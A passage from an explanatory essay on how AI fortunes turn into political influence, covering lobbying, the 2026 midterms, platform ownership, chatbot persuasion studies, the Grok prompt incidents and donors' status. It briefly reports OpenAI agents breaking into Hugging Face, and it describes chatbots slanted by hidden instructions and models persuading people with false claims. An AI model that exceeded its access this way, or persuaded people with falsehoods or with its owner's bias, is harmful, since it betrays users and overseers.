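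Nvidia's greatest success came from chief executive Jensen Huang's close relationship with Trump. After months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. But none had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Members of both parties now want stricter controls. Trump has also taken an unusual interest in how Nvidia is run. When Huang resigned in November 2026, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to take him back, and it did so within 11 days. Huang depends on Trump's goodwill and Trump wants Nvidia to do well, so it isn't obvious which has more influence over the other.

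On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House. They promised to govern the development of their systems through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", Infobae reports, but it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no automatic penalty. This was a good result for companies that feared a strict law, especially since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier. But outside audits could uncover problems that lead to a law, and the accord didn't stop the Federal Trade Commission from sending OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for information about safety incidents.

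The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business does best in "quiet politics", where voters aren't paying attention. These cases mostly fit his argument. The industry did badly when senators had to vote in public on state AI laws, and better when one official could decide or when the details of a bill were still open. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The industry's opponents may therefore win most of the arguments and still fail to get a law passed.

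### What AI changes

So far, AI has affected political influence mainly by creating large fortunes very quickly. Most of the methods for turning that money into influence would have been familiar to a railway owner in the 1880s. Companies have long hired people with connections to senators, and the super PACs copied the crypto industry's methods.

Governments need to learn more from the companies they regulate in AI than in most other industries. An inspector can test a factory's waste water with ordinary equipment, but testing an unreleased model requires access from its developer, and few people outside the industry have the skills to do it well. Developers can therefore influence which risks officials take seriously, even without lobbying. Governments that come to rely on a few companies' models for cyber defence or public services would also find it harder to punish those companies.

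AI could also make lobbying cheaper. It can already help people read long bills, draft amendments and prepare comments on regulations, which should benefit a small charity more than a company that can afford lawyers. But the 24% fall in a lobbyist's revenue when their old boss leaves the Senate suggests that clients pay a good deal for personal connections, which a chatbot can't provide. If everyone can produce excellent comments, officials will have too many to read and may rely even more on people they know, which would preserve rich donors' main advantage.

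Staff are another check on donors that AI might weaken. If OpenAI hadn't needed the employees who objected to Brockman's donations, he could have ignored them. AI might also help donors persuade voters directly, and in the longer run governments might no longer need taxpayers.

### A second Gilded Age?

*AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026) argues that AI will do more harm because it has arrived in a country where a few billionaires already have enormous wealth and political influence. Krugman thinks 1950s America, with its progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy, would have contained much of the damage. In *Private Power and Democracy's Decline*, the economist Mordecai Kurz describes how such wealth and influence can sustain themselves. New technology gives its owners market power, which makes them rich, and they use their wealth to keep governments from intervening.

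The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman compares the present to the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth century, when industrialists such as John D. Rockefeller dominated the American economy. The comparison works well for campaign money. In 1896 Standard Oil gave $250,000 to William McKinley's presidential campaign, and McKinley won. But the Gilded Age ended. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, and the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Krugman allows for a similar change, saying that AI itself might provoke a backlash against oligarchy.

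The midterms suggest that such a backlash has begun. Democratic leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports and the industry's ties to the White House. According to Lau and colleagues, a new caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen House members from both parties. But some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI because they want to protect their own authority. Nvidia has responded to the political shift by looking for lobbyists with Democratic connections.

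Rivalry between companies limits their political influence less than it appears to. Public First's money made it harder for Leading the Future to decide elections by itself, but NDTV Profit notes that both groups are funded largely by technology money and that both promote AI. They are likely to disagree about safety rules but agree on other issues, such as taxes on AI companies. Voters who want less AI altogether have no comparable donor. However, Guardrails Alliance, which opposes industry-backed candidates, helped defeat Flint and a California congressman while spending only a little over $1 million against them.

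Krugman and Kurz are right that large fortunes give their owners far more political opportunities than other people have, and the access experiment supports them. But neither explains the 2026 results very well. Hostile voters limited the influence of wealth more than rival donors did, at least on issues the voters had heard of. Voters may lose interest, though, while companies employ lobbyists every year. The Gilded Age reforms took decades, and nobody knows whether there will be that much time to respond to AI.

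### Limits on donations and lobbying

The United States limits gifts to candidates but not independent spending, because the Supreme Court treats such spending as protected speech. Canada limits individuals to giving each federal party about C$1,750 a year, bans donations from companies and unions, and limits what outside groups can spend during campaigns. France also bans corporate donations and caps individual gifts to parties at €7,500 a year. Britain doesn't limit the size of donations, but it caps what parties can spend on a campaign and bans paid political advertising on television and radio. A British billionaire can therefore pay for most of a party's campaign but can't make it many times larger than its rivals'.

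Some of the best evidence on campaign spending limits comes from Brazil, which capped spending in mayoral elections in 2016. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz, Frederico Finan and Carlos Varjão compared similar towns that had stricter or looser limits because of the formula used to set the caps. Stricter limits attracted more candidates, including less wealthy ones, and made incumbents less likely to be reelected. They didn't noticeably improve health or education in the short run.

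Rich countries rarely cap lobbying, because citizens need to be able to petition their governments and officials need to hear from the people they regulate. These countries rely more on disclosure and on waiting periods for former officials. Former US senators must wait two years before they lobby Congress, and former members of the House must wait one. Canada makes its former ministers and senior officials wait five years. A longer wait should do more to reduce the value of connections, since more old colleagues will have left office. But companies can often still hire former officials as advisers during the wait.

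Wealthy people also shift their money to whatever the law still allows, as richer draftees did when they could no longer pay a fee and hired substitutes instead. American donors who reach the limit on donations to candidates give to super PACs, and those who want secrecy can give to certain nonprofits that don't have to name them. A billionaire in a country that closed both routes could still buy a newspaper. Limits on donations and lobbying also do little to reduce a government's dependence on a company. Even if Canada stops an AI developer from giving money to a party, the developer can still offer to build a data centre in Canada and then threaten to build it elsewhere.

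## From AI systems and platforms to influence over beliefs

A billionaire who can't give money to a party can still buy a platform its voters read. Elon Musk paid $44 billion for Twitter in 2022, about a hundred times what he spent on the 2026 midterms, and renamed it X. As its owner, he can decide how it ranks posts for hundreds of millions of users. AI provides two more ways to influence beliefs. A campaign can use chatbots to argue with voters one at a time, and a company whose AI assistant people rely on can shape the advice they get. Musk's xAI has built its assistant, Grok, into X.

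### Owning the channel

Some of the best evidence that a channel can change votes comes from television. Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in 1996, and some American towns got it years before their neighbours, largely because of their cable companies' deals. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. That came to about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election that George W. Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes. Republican Senate candidates gained too, although Fox News hardly covered most of their races, so the channel seems to have changed viewers' general outlook as well as their opinion of Bush.

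Silvio Berlusconi's television channels helped him win votes without airing political arguments for him. They reached some parts of Italy before others in the early 1980s and showed entertainment, with no news until 1991. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei found that places with early access gave his party about one percentage point more of the vote when he first ran in 1994, and that the difference lasted for five elections. People who had watched as children did worse on cognitive tests as adults and took less part in civic life. Berlusconi probably hadn't planned any of this, since he entered politics about a decade after the channels spread.

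On social media, an algorithm usually decides which posts come first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. They paid each person to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They also became 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably, but their party loyalties didn't change.

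Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it, probably because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then keep appearing in the chronological feed. This might also explain why other experiments have found little effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that showing people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics didn't make them less polarised, but these people had already been using Facebook's algorithm. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found that slanted YouTube recommendations also had little effect, though only over a short period.

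The experiment on X doesn't show that Musk ordered the conservative tilt. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used Twitter's own data from before he bought the company and found that the algorithm amplified mainstream right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries. A feed designed to hold people's attention can also favour some kinds of politics without anybody intending it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter's algorithm showed users more partisan posts, and more hostility towards the other side, than a chronological feed did.

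A platform owner who wanted to change users' opinions could probably do so. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment in which researchers used a browser extension, without X's help, to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds. This changed how warmly users felt about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. A platform's owner could rerank every user's feed without telling them.

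### Arguing with people one at a time

Chatbots can change political opinions in a single conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale. On average, the conversations moved them about nine points towards the model's side compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

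AI was most persuasive when it gave people a lot of facts and evidence. Tailoring its arguments to each person, which many people worry about, added less than one point to its persuasive effect. The size of the model mattered less than how developers trained it afterwards. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5. They also made a small open model as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by training a second model to choose its most convincing replies. A political group could therefore build a persuasive AI without owning a leading AI company, which makes this ability harder to monopolise than the best models.

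Unlike these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them.

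| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, so a campaign office with a good library of answers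 might do better.

AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When the donors got another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

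Persuasive models weren't always accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of models' claims were more accurate than not, but the figure for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to rely on facts and evidence. In the 2026 experiments, false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. But false claims don't seem necessary for persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model in the 2025 experiments to invent information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. A developer who insisted on accuracy might therefore give up little persuasive power.

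### Supplying the assistant

People who ask an assistant for advice have already decided to listen to it. They may also be less guarded than they would be with a canvasser, because they started the conversation and usually want help.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested biased chatbots on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Some participants talked to a chatbot with hidden instructions to lean left or right, and others talked to a chatbot without such instructions. They gave opinions on unfamiliar policies and, in a separate task, acted as a mayor dividing money between services such as welfare and public safety. Members of both parties moved towards the chatbot's bias, even when it went against their own politics. People who said they knew more about AI moved less.

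The bias need not be deliberate. Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the 2024 presidential candidates with three AI models that nobody had told to persuade them. Joe Biden's lead over Trump among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. An assistant can also change people's opinions while it helps them write. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. Those who used it argued for that side more often and moved towards it in a survey afterwards. All three experiments measured opinions soon after a short session, so they provide little evidence about the effects of relying on one assistant for years.

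Grok, xAI's chatbot, is the best-documented case of a company changing a chatbot's political answers. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. A month later, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail" and said he was working on it. In July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company removed the instruction.

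The New York Times put 41 political questions to versions of Grok from May and July. By July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left. Within days, Musk's company could change what millions of people read, but it couldn't do so precisely, and outsiders quickly noticed. A company that made smaller changes on subjects few people were checking might avoid the embarrassment and scrutiny.

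Governments can also decide what an assistant will discuss. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

### Why persuasive AI may not bring much power

Policy conversations in the 2026 experiments had a median length of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Most people don't want to discuss policy with a chatbot for that long. If a campaign got 2% of voters to have one of these conversations and each moved by 12.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by about a quarter of a point. If the effect on each person later fell to 1.9 points, the average change would be only 0.04 points. Fox News had a much weaker effect per hour of attention, but people chose to watch it for years.

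Opponents can use the same tools. If two opposing campaigns each send a good chatbot to the same voter, much of their influence should cancel out. A small open model can be very persuasive, so charities and local activists could probably afford one too. The richer side could still pay to reach more people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could also favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

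People's distrust of a source offers some protection, but perhaps less than one would hope. On X, the shift to the right came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. Maja Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio increased antisemitism in parts of Germany with a long history of it, but reduced it in parts without that history. Yet Fox News affected votes as much in 2004, when most viewers must have known its politics, as it did in 2000. Studies also haven't found that telling people AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. Scarce attention and competition between persuaders therefore seem to protect people better than scepticism does.

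### When only one side has the advantage

Nearly everyone, including most people who are powerful now, would lose if a tiny group took control of a country, so they have a reason to stop it. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar worries that people might not realise what was happening in time, or might not manage to act together. She calls this "epistemic interference", which includes both deliberate deception and changes that would favour a few people without anyone planning it.

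Secrecy is one of Hadshar's main concerns. An AI company or government might hide what its best systems can do or how it uses them, and some of its reasons could be good, such as keeping dangerous information from spreading. Even with excellent chatbots, opponents can't argue against a project they don't know exists. She also thinks AI might change the world so quickly that only people with the best models and the most computing power could keep up, while everyone else debated a situation that had already changed.

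Campaigns could also concentrate on a few people. The United States Congress has 535 voting members, so a company could spend a million dollars on AI labour to influence each of them for a total of about half a billion dollars. Hadshar imagines AI studying each member and offering help with their reelection. Members' limited attention wouldn't protect them much, because they and their staff have to listen to somebody about every bill. An opponent with the same model but less money couldn't do nearly as much research on each member.

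In her fictional scenario, two AI companies want to merge, and citizens ask their AI advisers whether the merger is a good idea. Most of the advisers run on the two companies' models and argue that it is in the national interest, with no rival present to reply. The same could happen with more than two suppliers if they all wanted the same thing, such as lower taxes on AI companies. There is no good evidence that today's assistants give slanted advice about such taxes. If they did, asking a second assistant might only make a user more confident in the wrong answer.

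Hadshar calls this the least studied of the dynamics she describes. She acknowledges that people may already be good at resisting manipulation. She thinks interference with public understanding probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration by itself, but would be more dangerous combined with great wealth or an attempt to seize power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she would expect only moderate concentration if AI never improved beyond its current level.

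AI could instead help people understand what powerful organisations are doing. It can read thousands of pages of contracts for a local newspaper with two reporters. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Later work by Costello and colleagues found that AI could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether assistants inform or mislead the public will depend a good deal on the people who train and instruct them.

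### Disclosure, audits and choice

Companies could publish the instructions they give their models. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompt after the May 2025 incident, so in July reporters could read the new line about politically incorrect claims and connect it with Grok's output. Publication helped them explain the problem but didn't prevent it. Training also shapes a model's answers, so a company could build in a political bias that its published instructions wouldn't reveal.

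Disclosure does less for ordinary users than for reporters. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran an experiment in which people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were high. People who knew about this incentive didn't discount the advice enough. The advisers also exaggerated more after disclosing their conflict of interest, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning.

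Outside audits can find biases that a company doesn't disclose. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* used dummy accounts to show that the app gave apparent Republicans more content from their own side than it gave apparent Democrats. Auditing an AI assistant is harder because people ask it almost anything. Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models often gave different political opinions when they could answer freely than when a test made them choose from a list. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in many of the answers, and they saw less of a slant when the researchers asked the models for neutral answers.

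In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. A government that applied these criteria unfairly could use its contracts to push companies towards its own opinions. Using several independent auditors with published methods would be safer than relying on one official test. The auditors should also ask the models about antitrust, AI taxes and the supplier's own record, because an assistant could be balanced between Republicans and Democrats and still favour the company that made it.

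The evidence for giving people more providers is better, though it comes from television. Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. Between 2008 and 2012, Italy switched to digital television region by region, which gave viewers about ten times as many free channels. Guglielmo Barone, Francesco D'Acunto and Gaia Narciso found that the switch reduced the vote share of Berlusconi's coalition by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points, far more than most effects found in this field.

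People can easily watch several television channels, but they might stick with one AI assistant because it becomes more useful as it learns about them. Letting them take their chat histories to a competitor would make switching easier. Some people would probably choose an assistant that agreed with them, as many do with newspapers, so competition might produce several biased assistants instead of a neutral one. Having several would still make it harder for any one owner to mislead the whole country. But competition would do little about a bias that all the companies had a reason to share, unless some assistants came from universities, charities or public broadcasters that didn't share it.

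## From wealth and influence to status, and back

People who can't check a claim often go by who made it. A famous engineer's opinion of AI therefore counts for more than a stranger's, whether readers see it in a newspaper, a social media feed or an AI assistant's answer. Rich people can gain this kind of status in several ways, and some have earned it.

### Class, status and party

Max Weber distinguished class, status and party, which often go together. Class depends on what someone can sell in a market, such as land or labour. Status is honour that other people grant, and groups with high status usually share a style of life and marry among themselves. A party is any organisation that people form to gain power. A duke with no money has high status and a weak class position, while a union of badly paid workers can be a strong party.

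Weber thought that property didn't bring honour automatically, but that in the long run it did very regularly. The delay could last a generation. An old family might refuse to receive a newly rich manufacturer but accept his children once they had gone to the right schools. Power didn't always bring honour either. Weber's example was the American party boss, who ran a city and gave up any hope of respectability.

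### Prestige and intimidation

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White explain one source of status in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). A young hunter learns faster by copying a good hunter than by trial and error, and faster still if he can stay close and watch. So he flatters the expert and does him favours in return for access. Prestige is the deference experts receive in this way, and people give it freely. A newcomer who can't tell who is skilled can copy whoever the others defer to. This shortcut saves time, but it also lets someone with little skill stay prestigious.

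The other source is intimidation, which psychologists call dominance. Humans share it with many other animals. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) tested whether both sources work among adults in the same group. The study put 191 students into 36 groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and every member would get a $5 bonus if it was good. Afterwards the students rated how much they feared and respected one another. The table shows how closely these ratings were related to other measures, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

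| Correlation with | Intimidation | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as group members saw it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, as outside observers saw it | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Being liked by group members | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Both kinds of student seemed influential, though only the respected ones were well liked. Their measured effect on the group's decision was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.17 that accounts for about 3% of the variation. Cheng and colleagues didn't assign anyone to be intimidating, and the ratings came after the discussion, so students who got their way might have seemed more forceful or more expert as a result. The intimidation was also mild, averaging 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the students had no way to punish each other. The experiment is decent evidence that pushy people can get their way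 in a short meeting, but little evidence of what a frightening employer can do.

Prestige may follow skill less reliably than it is supposed to. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found both prestige and dominance hierarchies in existing groups, and neither kind of rank was related to how much people knew about the task. According to *Rebels with a cause?*, people are usually reluctant to choose an intimidating leader, but less so when the economy is uncertain or their group is competing with another. Rapid automation or a race between countries to build AI could create these conditions.

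Money makes prestige harder to distinguish from intimidation. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in humans*, count the ability to withhold benefits as a source of intimidation, and warn that observers can mistake intimidation for prestige. A museum director who praises a donor may admire him or may fear losing the next gift, and visitors who hear the speech can't easily tell which.

### How money becomes esteem

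Thorstein Veblen, who coined the term "conspicuous consumption" in 1899, argued that extravagant spending impresses people because only the rich can afford the waste. Rob Nelissen and Marijn Meijers found a small-scale example of this in a Dutch shopping centre. When a woman in a sweater with a designer logo asked shoppers to answer a survey, 52% agreed, compared with about 14% when the sweater had no logo. The experiment had few participants, and the true effect is probably smaller.

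Giving money away can raise a person's status more than spending it, because it suggests generosity as well as wealth. Donors seem to care who knows what they gave. William Harbaugh found that when a law school published its donors' names in categories by gift size, many alumni gave exactly the minimum for a category. The rewards of giving can also compound. *By Reverence, Not Fear* describes the "Big Man" of Melanesian villages, whose wealth and skill attract followers. He organises their work and shares the surplus they produce, which attracts more followers.

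A university would embarrass itself by selling honour openly, but it can acceptably name a building after a donor, partly because both sides can treat the naming as gratitude. Bourdieu described this kind of disguised exchange.

### Jensen Huang's gifts and honours

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has earned a good deal of his reputation. He co-founded the company in 1993, and its chips made modern AI practical to train. The engineering society IEEE (2026) gave him its Medal of Honor for his leadership in developing graphics processors and applying them to science and AI. He was also one of seven winners of the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, as SVDaily's *King Charles Honors NVIDIA's Jensen Huang* (2025) reported. The others included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two researchers who did much to create the field of AI and have no comparable fortune. Huang donated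 the IEEE medal's cash prize to graduate scholarships, and his family foundation added to it, according to AAP's *IEEE Celebrates Global Engineering and Technology Excellence at 2026 Honors Ceremony* (2026).

Other marks of esteem followed directly from money. Huang and his wife Lori gave $30 million towards Stanford's engineering centre, which opened in 2010 with his name on it, according to Hindustan Times' *A $30m pledge from Jensen and Lori Huang*. In 2022 they gave $50 million to Oregon State University, where they met, for a research complex now named after them. In July 2026 they gave $75 million for an art and design college at Vanderbilt University's planned San Francisco campus, which will also be named after them. The three gifts total $155 million, less than 0.2% of the $98.7 billion that Forbes estimated Huang was worth in March 2025.

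The gifts also helped direct other people's money. Vanderbilt's was a matching gift, and Mint's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, wife donate $75 million to Vanderbilt University* (2026) reports that other donors had already promised more than 40% of what the university needed to match it in full. Oregon State planned to ask the state for $75 million in bonds to match private gifts and its own money, according to VentureBeat's *Nvidia's founding couple donates $50M for AI computing at alma mater* (2022). Its complex will contain an Nvidia supercomputer, so students will learn on the company's hardware. The Huangs' foundation has also given universities and nonprofits $108.3 million worth of computing time. It bought the time from CoreWeave, a cloud company that runs on Nvidia's chips and has received a $2 billion investment from Nvidia. Researchers can do useful work with it, and Nvidia gains future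 customers.

In April 2025 Huang signed an agreement with Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, to bring AI courses and technology into the state's schools. The state committed $10 million, including about $1.5 million for an Nvidia programme at Oregon colleges, which has since been paused indefinitely. These details come from KLCC's *What does Jensen Huang's Nvidia departure mean for OSU's Huang research complex?* (2026). Huang's gifts may have helped him get a hearing, but the head of such a large chip company could probably get a meeting with any governor, so we can't separate the effect of esteem from that of Nvidia's importance in this case.

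In November 2026, just after Huang stepped down, KLCC reported a university spokesman as saying there were no plans to change the complex or its name. Huang was soon back in his job, so this is weak evidence that a name will stay up after its donor loses his position. Institutions do remove names if a donor's reputation gets bad enough. Several museums, including the Louvre and the Metropolitan Museum, removed the Sackler name after the public came to associate the family with the opioid OxyContin.

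### What status brings back

Jürgen Huber and colleagues measured deference among people who are supposed to judge work on its merits. They asked academics to review a finance paper written by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known co-author. When reviewers saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the co-author's. If reputation makes that much difference to experts, legislators with less time and knowledge probably rely on it too.

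Status also gives people access to lawmakers. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited Huang, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others to a private discussion of AI that more than 60 senators attended. Union and civil rights leaders also came, but many of the guests were technology executives. A senator who wants to understand AI has good reason to ask the people who build it, though those people have a financial interest in the answer.

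*By Reverence, Not Fear* cites an experiment in which young children were twice as likely to copy an adult whom bystanders watched as one whom bystanders ignored. A founder whom other founders admire can therefore spread opinions about regulation or working hours without paying anyone to promote them.

Even so, a lot of status is mostly display. King Charles, who presented the Queen Elizabeth Prize, has the highest rank in Britain but in practice can't refuse to sign a law. He has had access to ministers, though, which gave him influence without control. As Prince of Wales, he wrote to them about farming, army helicopters and other subjects, and they wrote back.

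Adam Lovett says in *Wealth, Power, and Equality* that he doesn't object to people admiring Roger Federer far more than they admire him. He thinks inequalities of esteem are objectionable only when they lead to inequalities of power, though he also calls esteem an enormous source of power. A useful test is what happens to people who ignore or offend the admired person. A tennis fan can ignore Federer's advice and lose nothing, but a researcher who offends her laboratory's donor might lose her job, and then the donor's power over her comes more from his money than from his prestige.

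### Goods that can't become plentiful

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth can't supply everything people want, including what he called positional goods. There are only so many houses on a beautiful bay, and a degree doesn't help anyone stand out if everyone has one. Competing for these goods is like standing on tiptoe in a crowd. When the front row does it, the people behind have to do the same to see as much as before.

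Suppose Ann has $2 million, Ben has $1.8 million, and both want the same house above all else. Ann gets it for slightly more than $1.8 million. If both become ten times richer, she still gets it, for slightly more than $18 million. But if Ann becomes ten times richer and Ben twenty times, Ben gets the house, even though Ann can now afford ten times as much of everything that factories make.

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested how much people care about relative standing itself by asking 257 students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the lower income. Far fewer would accept less holiday time in order to have more than other people. These were hypothetical choices by an unusual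 group, but they suggest that people care about rank much more for some goods than for others.

Ricardo Perez-Truglia found real-life evidence in Norway. Tax records there had long been public, but in 2001 newspapers put them online, where anyone could easily look up a neighbour's income. The gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29%. Putting the records online didn't change anyone's income, so the gap probably grew because people knew more about how their incomes compared with others'.

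Absolute income matters too. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and found no evidence that this pattern stops above a certain income. That would be surprising if people cared only about their rank among their neighbours.

### Would abundance make rank matter more?

If AI made food, housing and medicine very cheap, people would have more money and time to compete for what was still scarce, such as a seafront house or a famous person's attention. Status would then make up a larger share of their worries, even if they worried about it no more than they do now. Someone who spends eight hours a week worrying about rent and two worrying about status would be much better off if she no longer had to worry about rent, even though her only remaining worry would be status.

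Trammell similarly guesses that if everyone got radically longer lives and a huge quantity of amazing goods, this would outweigh most people's jealousy of those who got more, though he adds that nobody knows. He is probably right about health, since a person whose cancer is cured doesn't need her neighbour to stay ill. The claim is weaker for goods such as cars, where part of the appeal is having a better one than other people.

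Ben Thompson accepts in Stratechery that happiness depends on comparison. His first flight, at about ten, gave him some status in the small Wisconsin town where he grew up, because many of his friends had never flown. Now anyone can open Instagram and see strangers on private jets. Perez-Truglia's results support him on this. Thompson even suggests that settling other galaxies would help, because people wouldn't compare themselves with anyone so far away.

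But he objects to the assumption that abundance will end people's desire for each other's company and attention but not their envy. He expects courtship and its status games to support an economy of their own. He also thinks that AI is bad at creating common ground because it gives each user a different answer, whereas writers and podcasters can give communities something to gather around. More communities could spread status more widely. Only ten of 1,000 people can be in the top ten of a single ranking, but if they form 50 clubs of 20, half of them can be in the top ten of their club.

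Whether status would spread in this way depends on how people choose whom to follow. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so. The winners differed a lot between groups of listeners, so luck mattered as well as quality. Henrich and Gil-White's theory predicts this sort of copying, which suggests that even if people had more time for human performers, they could still give most of their attention to a few of them.

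The view mentioned earlier, that nobody needs to care who owns the machines once everyone has plenty, is plausible for personal consumption but much less so for Hirsch's scarce places, which would go to the highest bidder.

There is almost no direct evidence of how AI affects any of this. Nobody has measured whether AI makes it easier to turn wealth into esteem, and no society has had the kind of abundance described in these arguments. The experiment with art prints mentioned earlier is relevant, but bids for prints are too narrow a measure to support a theory of rank.

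Some evidence suggests that AI can make earned esteem harder to get. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for a worker whose application was closely tailored to the job, because tailoring took effort and good workers tended to make it. After ChatGPT, employers would no longer pay more. In Galdin and Silbert's model, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often without this signal. If careful work no longer helps unknown people stand out, employers and readers may rely more on famous names and expensive degrees, which would help those who already have status or the money to acquire it.

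### Can norms cut the tie between wealth and esteem?

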